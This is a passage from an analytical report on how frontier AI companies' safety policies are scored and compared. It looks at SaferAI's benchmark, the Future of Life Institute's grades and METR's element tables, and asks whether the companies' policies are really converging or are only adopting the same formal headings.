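The choice of benchmark also keeps every total low. One criterion requires a company to express the risk it will accept as a numerical probability multiplied by a numerical severity, and all twelve companies score 0% on it. Nuclear engineers can estimate such probabilities from past component failures, but AI developers mostly lack comparable data, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Aviation's methods also deal largely with accidents, while many AI risks involve people who deliberately try to get around safeguards.

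Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural for such a young field. But they have good reason to use it, because the public may expect AI companies to provide the same assurance as other dangerous industries. A criterion on which every company scores zero can reveal an industry-wide problem, though it does not help rank the companies.

The weights are a matter of judgement too. Two simple changes to the four dimensions show how much they matter:

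| Change | What happens to the ranking |
|---|---|
| Leave out governance | OpenAI (33%) overtakes Anthropic (29%); G42 drops from third to fifth |
| Count risk treatment twice | Google DeepMind moves just ahead of Meta |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in both tests, and Magic, Naver and Cohere take the bottom three. The broad groups are therefore fairly stable, but a difference of one or two points between companies ranked next to each other means little.

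A higher graded score does not guarantee better protection, a limit that METR's marks share. The criteria test whether a policy describes a process, and the grades mostly reflect how fully and firmly it does so. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining a capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, even if it then hired an unqualified auditor.

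A different concern is that SaferAI helped write G42's policy and then scored it using criteria derived from SaferAI's own framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has the highest score on several criteria, including yearly external audits and a risk committee of senior managers, at 90% each.

The study discloses the connection in footnotes. G42's promises of a committee and a yearly audit are specific and deserve credit. But a policy written with help from the people who set the scoring criteria is likely to score well whether or not its protections are better. G42's high score is therefore weaker evidence of good risk management than the same score would be for a company without such help. METR also helped G42, so its marks are not an independent check.

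### Why other graders rank the companies differently

AI Lab Watch scores Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, whereas SaferAI scores Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider evidence that AI Lab Watch uses, such as safety research. Comparing only the policies, they preferred Meta's because it set out more concrete threat scenarios and more detailed plans for monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind hedged more.

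That explanation fits AI Lab Watch, but it does not fully account for the Future of Life Institute's results. The institute's AI Safety Index grades policies separately, using four indicators that follow SaferAI's four dimensions. For the 2026 edition, SaferAI shared the evidence behind its own assessment. The institute's expert reviewers then assigned the grades themselves, without fixed weights. The table shows their grades for the five companies that both SaferAI and the institute assess.

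| Company | SaferAI | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ | D |

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Meta and Google DeepMind the same grade. By December, they rated Google DeepMind level with Anthropic and OpenAI, although Stelling and colleagues had lowered several of Google DeepMind's scores because of its September policy revision. The two groups assessed the same policy under similar headings, so they probably disagreed because they gave different weight to hedged wording and other weaknesses.

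For these five companies, SaferAI's ranking and the July 2026 ranking differ only in the places of Meta and Google DeepMind. Four of the five have all nine METR marks, but each of those four received a different grade in July 2026.

Reviewers were free to weigh the evidence as they liked when they set the 2026 grades. Anthropic's grade rose to B- after it had narrowed its promise to pause, a change that the institute urged it to reverse. Reviewers complained that retreats from such pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They may have decided that other improvements, such as Anthropic's commitments on outside audits, outweighed the loss, but the letter grade doesn't show whether they did. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for their policies although neither has published one, while DeepSeek, which also has no policy, received an F.

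The 34% and 8% describe the policies of 2025. SaferAI's figures are the older ones, from scores on 65 criteria that it released in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The later study by Stelling and colleagues closed before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

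*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had earlier proposed grading the policies from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators, to judge their quality more directly. One criterion, *credibility*, is whether a policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Graders look for a clear causal explanation of how it would do so, evidence for that explanation, and agreement among experts. Another, *robustness*, covers safety margins and backup measures in case a test or safeguard fails. A threshold set far too high could pass SaferAI's criteria but should fail on credibility.

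The drawback of grading is that graders need much more expertise and have little evidence about which policies work. Alaga and colleagues warned that their criteria were hard to measure objectively and that graders might struggle to tell the six grades apart. They also weighted all criteria equally, though they conceded that some probably matter more.

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" proposes three ways to apply its rubric: a survey of outside experts, an audit with access to confidential information, or a *Delphi study*, in which experts grade the policies, discuss their reasons and may then change their grades. The Future of Life Institute's panel most resembles the survey. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or some gave an A and others an F. A Delphi study that published its anonymous grades from before and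 after the discussion would show how much the experts disagreed and how many changed their minds.

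## Do shared elements mean that developers are converging?

People who say that frontier AI safety policies are converging may mean that the policies have the same headings, that they impose similar obligations, or that they are becoming more alike. A table of common elements can seem to support all three claims, but each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
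| Same headings | One set of codes applied to every policy on one date | METR's table, with 89 of 108 possible marks |
| Similar obligations | A comparison of what triggers each duty, what the company must then do, and how firmly it promises to do it | Detailed comparisons of a few elements, which find large differences |
| Becoming more alike | The same codes applied to the same companies on at least two dates | METR's tables of March and December 2025, with some inconsistent coding |

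METR's marks are reasonable evidence that the policies share headings, but they provide little evidence about obligations, which the detailed evidence suggests differ. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's counts as a comparison of structure, then show how much the thresholds vary. They warn that when outsiders cannot compare thresholds, a company can defend a fast or open release while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'.

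*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, January 2025) also found "substantial disparities" between the policies and no harmonised approach. At the time, the second draft of the EU Code of Practice called for companies to define their risk tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The final measure, as METR quotes it, requires measurable tiers but does not mention a common scale, so two companies could both comply and still have tiers that can't be compared.

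### The precedent of AI ethics guidelines

Researchers faced the same problem with earlier documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 sets of principles or guidelines for ethical AI. Private companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had written 19 of them, and government agencies 18.

The review had two stages. Jobin and colleagues first coded the ethical ideas in each document and grouped them under 11 principles, which let them count how many documents mentioned each one. They then examined what the documents meant by each principle and what they recommended. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half:

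| Principle | Documents | Some of the things it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | Disclosing source code, the use of data, or a system's limitations |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | Avoiding bias, letting people appeal decisions, or sharing the benefits of AI |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 (71%) | Preventing bodily harm, discrimination, or violations of privacy |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | Holding developers, designers, institutions or the industry to account |
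| Privacy | 47 (56%) | Technical protections, more research, or new regulation |

Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents were converging on these five principles but differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, what or whom they applied to, and how to put them into practice. On transparency, for example, data protection offices and non-profits were the main groups proposing audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. A company and a regulator could therefore both count towards the 73 while wanting very different amounts of outside scrutiny.

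The review also found a tension between avoiding harm at all costs and weighing risks against benefits. Frontier AI safety policies contain a similar tension. In the versions METR coded, Meta would not release a model that remained at its High level of risk. Microsoft's executives considered whether a model's marginal benefits outweighed "any residual risk", although they also required that risk to be low or medium.

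The counts in the ethics review depend on the categories, just as METR's do, because broader categories are easier to satisfy. Transparency combines eight codes, including "communication" and "showing", whereas trust, which appears in 28 documents, has only one. Jobin and colleagues list the codes behind each principle, so readers can check how broad each one is, while METR defines each element but provides no such list.

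The 84 documents are not all independent either. Three are reports by the AI Now Institute, and two are successive versions of the same text from the engineering body IEEE. Principles shared within each of these groups partly reflect the same organisation repeating its own views.

The review gives strong evidence of shared principles and of different interpretations, but weaker evidence that agreement was growing. Jobin and colleagues call the convergence "emerging", but they counted the documents as a single group. They found that 88% had appeared after 2016, which shows that more organisations were writing guidelines. To show that the guidelines were becoming more alike, they would have had to compare earlier documents with later ones.

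### Are the policies becoming more alike?

METR's two tables from 2025 cover the same twelve companies and nine elements, so comparing them gives a rough test of convergence. One simple measure of similarity is the share of elements on which two companies have the same mark, whether "present" or "absent". Averaged over all 66 pairs, this share rose from 67% in March to 73% in December.

Most of that increase comes from four marks that METR changed although the relevant text apparently had not changed, so it is weak evidence of quick convergence. With those four marks held constant, the rise is about 1.5 percentage points, all of it from xAI, which had published a new policy in between.

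Starting the comparison further back would produce the opposite error, because the policies might seem to have diverged. METR's first three companies had every element on its list, while the twelve in December 2025 had 82% of the possible marks. The main difference between the two comparisons is the nine companies added in between.

Zhu avoids both problems by applying one codebook to successive versions of each company's policy. This shows how each company's policy has changed, but not whether it has become more like the others. Suppose one company says it "will pause" and another says it "may pause". The policies become more alike if the first company changes "will" to "may", but less alike if the second deletes its statement. Zhu would count either change as weakening or removing a commitment, so the finding that most changes did so is compatible with either convergence or divergence.

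A proper test of convergence would be to code all twelve policies as they stood on two dates and measure how much the companies differed on each date. Zhu's collection of policy versions would make this possible. Only seven of the companies had published more than one version by September 2026, so any convergence up to then would have to come from their revisions.

Such a test should also record whether standards are rising or falling, because companies can converge by lowering them. In the scenario Anterola and colleagues describe, one company adopts a weaker trigger for its safeguards and others come under pressure to match it.

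Some companies already take their competitors into account. Anthropic now promises to delay development only when it is clearly ahead, and OpenAI considers "marginal risk", which depends partly on what other developers do. METR's table has no row for commitments that depend on competitors, so it would not show if more companies adopted them.

### One request, many similar answers

When a similarity between policies is real, companies may have reached the same conclusions independently, copied one another, or responded to the same request. There is good evidence that a common request played a large part.

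The deadline for the Seoul promise was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, and seven of the nine policies that METR added in 2025 first appeared that month. The promise also specified much of what the policies should contain. The next table matches five of METR's elements to the Seoul text, as archived by AGORA, and to the clauses of the EU Code and SB 53 that METR quotes.

| METR element | Policies with it | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53 |
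|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | II: thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | Measure 4.1: measurable risk tiers | Item 2: thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Model weight security | 11 of 12 | III: "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" | Commitment 6: adequate cybersecurity | Item 7: security of unreleased weights |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 of 12 | III: safety measures such as changing how a system behaves | Commitment 5: appropriate safety mitigations | Item 3: mitigations based on assessments |
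| Halting development | 8 of 12 | IV: no development if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Measure 4.2: proceed only if risks are acceptable | No matching clause |
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | VI: internal governance, roles and resources | Measure 8.1: defined responsibilities | Items 5 and 9: third-party assessment and internal governance |

The Seoul request to companies covers evaluations but does not include capability elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities. If companies were mainly responding to that request, elicitation should be less common than the other elements. It is the rarest on METR's list, appearing in only four of the nine added policies. But halting development appears in only five of the nine, although the request includes it. The request therefore explains some of the pattern, and companies also seem to have been reluctant to promise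 to halt development, the most burdensome step.

Four companies, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon, covered elicitation without being asked to at Seoul. They may have decided independently that it was important, or they may have followed the earlier policies. G42 also had METR's help.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot explain those policies. The policies may have influenced the commitments instead, and METR's 2023 proposal had already influenced Anthropic's policy. METR's comparison was also partly circular at the start. In August 2024, METR quoted the first four paragraphs of the Seoul commitments and selected the three policies as examples that "include the above elements", so it was bound to find substantial overlap between the policies and the commitments.

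Twelve companies that cover the same subjects because governments asked them to are much weaker evidence of an industry consensus than twelve that chose those subjects independently. The shared elements still have some value, because governments asked for subjects they considered important and some signatories never published a policy.

Under the Seoul text, companies were also to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk, and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold. A table with a row for each of these details would be a closer test of whether companies kept their commitments than a table with a single row for thresholds.

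### Expected structures and actual practice

A theory from sociology predicts that organisations facing the same expectations will look alike on paper. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt a formal structure because society regards it as proper. Having the expected departments, programmes and procedures brings them legitimacy and resources, whether or not the structure improves the work. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind such structures "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking the results.

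General rules do not always suit particular work, so following them closely can make an organisation less effective. Many organisations respond by *decoupling*, or keeping the formal structure while doing daily work differently. They set vague goals, avoid close inspection and rely on trust. A hospital, for example, may describe its purpose as treating patients and pay little attention to how many it cures. As a result, organisations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but "may show much diversity in actual practice".

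Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but a school's results are much harder to assess. Success in preventing an AI catastrophe is even harder to judge, since a year without one may reflect good safeguards, weak models or luck. AI safety policies are therefore a plausible place to find decoupling, although the theory does not prove that it has occurred.

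Decoupling does not imply bad faith either. Meyer and Rowan argue that the confidence people show in a formal structure is "in no way fraudulent", because those who publicly commit to it often work hard behind the scenes to make things run well. A company might adopt a safety policy mainly because governments expect one and still have staff who take it seriously.

The text of a policy can show some of the signs the theory predicts, such as goals without measurable results or duties that nobody checks. Zhu looks for another sign in how companies describe their revisions. Companies protecting a formal image should be less open about unfavourable changes than about favourable ones. Zhu contrasts this with Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which specialisation prevented anyone from seeing the whole problem. Specialisation would leave gaps in the companies' accounts,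 but it would not make them omit one kind of change more than the other.

On Zhu's strict reading, companies' accounts were less clear about weakened commitments in seven of the eight revisions studied. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, but the overall difference nearly disappears on the lenient reading. Zhu also compares two public texts, the policy and the company's account of it, so a gap between them does not establish that the company acts differently from its policy.

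To tell whether developers' practices are converging, researchers need evidence from outside the policies, such as test records, dated release decisions, interviews with staff or audits. How firmly a policy is worded may not reflect how carefully a developer works. For example, coding xAI's policy could not have revealed that the model card for Grok 4 was missing.

Audits can close part of this gap. In the policy METR coded, Anthropic limited its yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could find that the company had skipped a required test, which would be direct evidence of decoupling, but it would not show whether the tests and safeguards reduced the risk.

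Legal penalties for breaking a published framework give companies a reason to make their policies and practices match, which they can do by improving the practices or weakening the policies. A comparison of policies would detect only the weakening.

### The case for simple lists

Simple lists are still useful, partly because they give readers a common vocabulary. Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels", OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" capability, and Anthropic built its early policies around "AI safety levels". METR's headings help readers find the corresponding passages in each document. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) separates capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood or severity of harm. But a shared term can hide a disagreement, such as whether xAI's limit on restricted answers is a capability threshold.

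Lists also make gaps easy to see. A reader of METR's table can see that five policies have no mark for elicitation and ask those companies why. But the missing marks have been less reliable than the "present" marks. Of the 24 missing marks in METR's March 2025 table, METR later changed four to "present" without any apparent change in the relevant text. It reversed none of the 84 "present" marks in that way. A gap in the table is therefore a good reason to search the policy again before criticising the company.

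Marking is also much faster than graded scoring, which helps because companies revise their policies so often. At ten minutes per mark, one person could recode METR's whole table in 18 hours. The speed matters only if someone does the recoding, though, and METR has not done it since December 2025.

A list can also help show that a practice is feasible. One clear example is enough for this, so the total number of marks hardly matters. Zhu, for instance, argues that the law should require companies to list every change they make to a policy, and points to Anthropic's redlines, which are strong evidence because Anthropic has published them. A promise is weaker evidence. Naver's plan for quarterly tests, which it later dropped, received a mark but did not show that such testing was practical.

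Finally, lawmakers can use a list of subjects to specify what every policy must cover. They may be unable to say how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, but they can require every developer to state and explain its own threshold. Pistillo expected in January 2025 that governments might incorporate the policies into regulation, and described what the draft EU Code required as "essentially, the core elements" of the existing documents. But a company can cover every subject with very modest promises, so the law would also need to set minimum standards for at least some subjects.

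The EU Code covers all nine of METR's elements, so if a company has signed it and has models covered by its safety chapter, including those elements is no longer a sign that the company independently agrees with its competitors. The informative differences are now in what each company promises under the required headings and what it adds beyond them.
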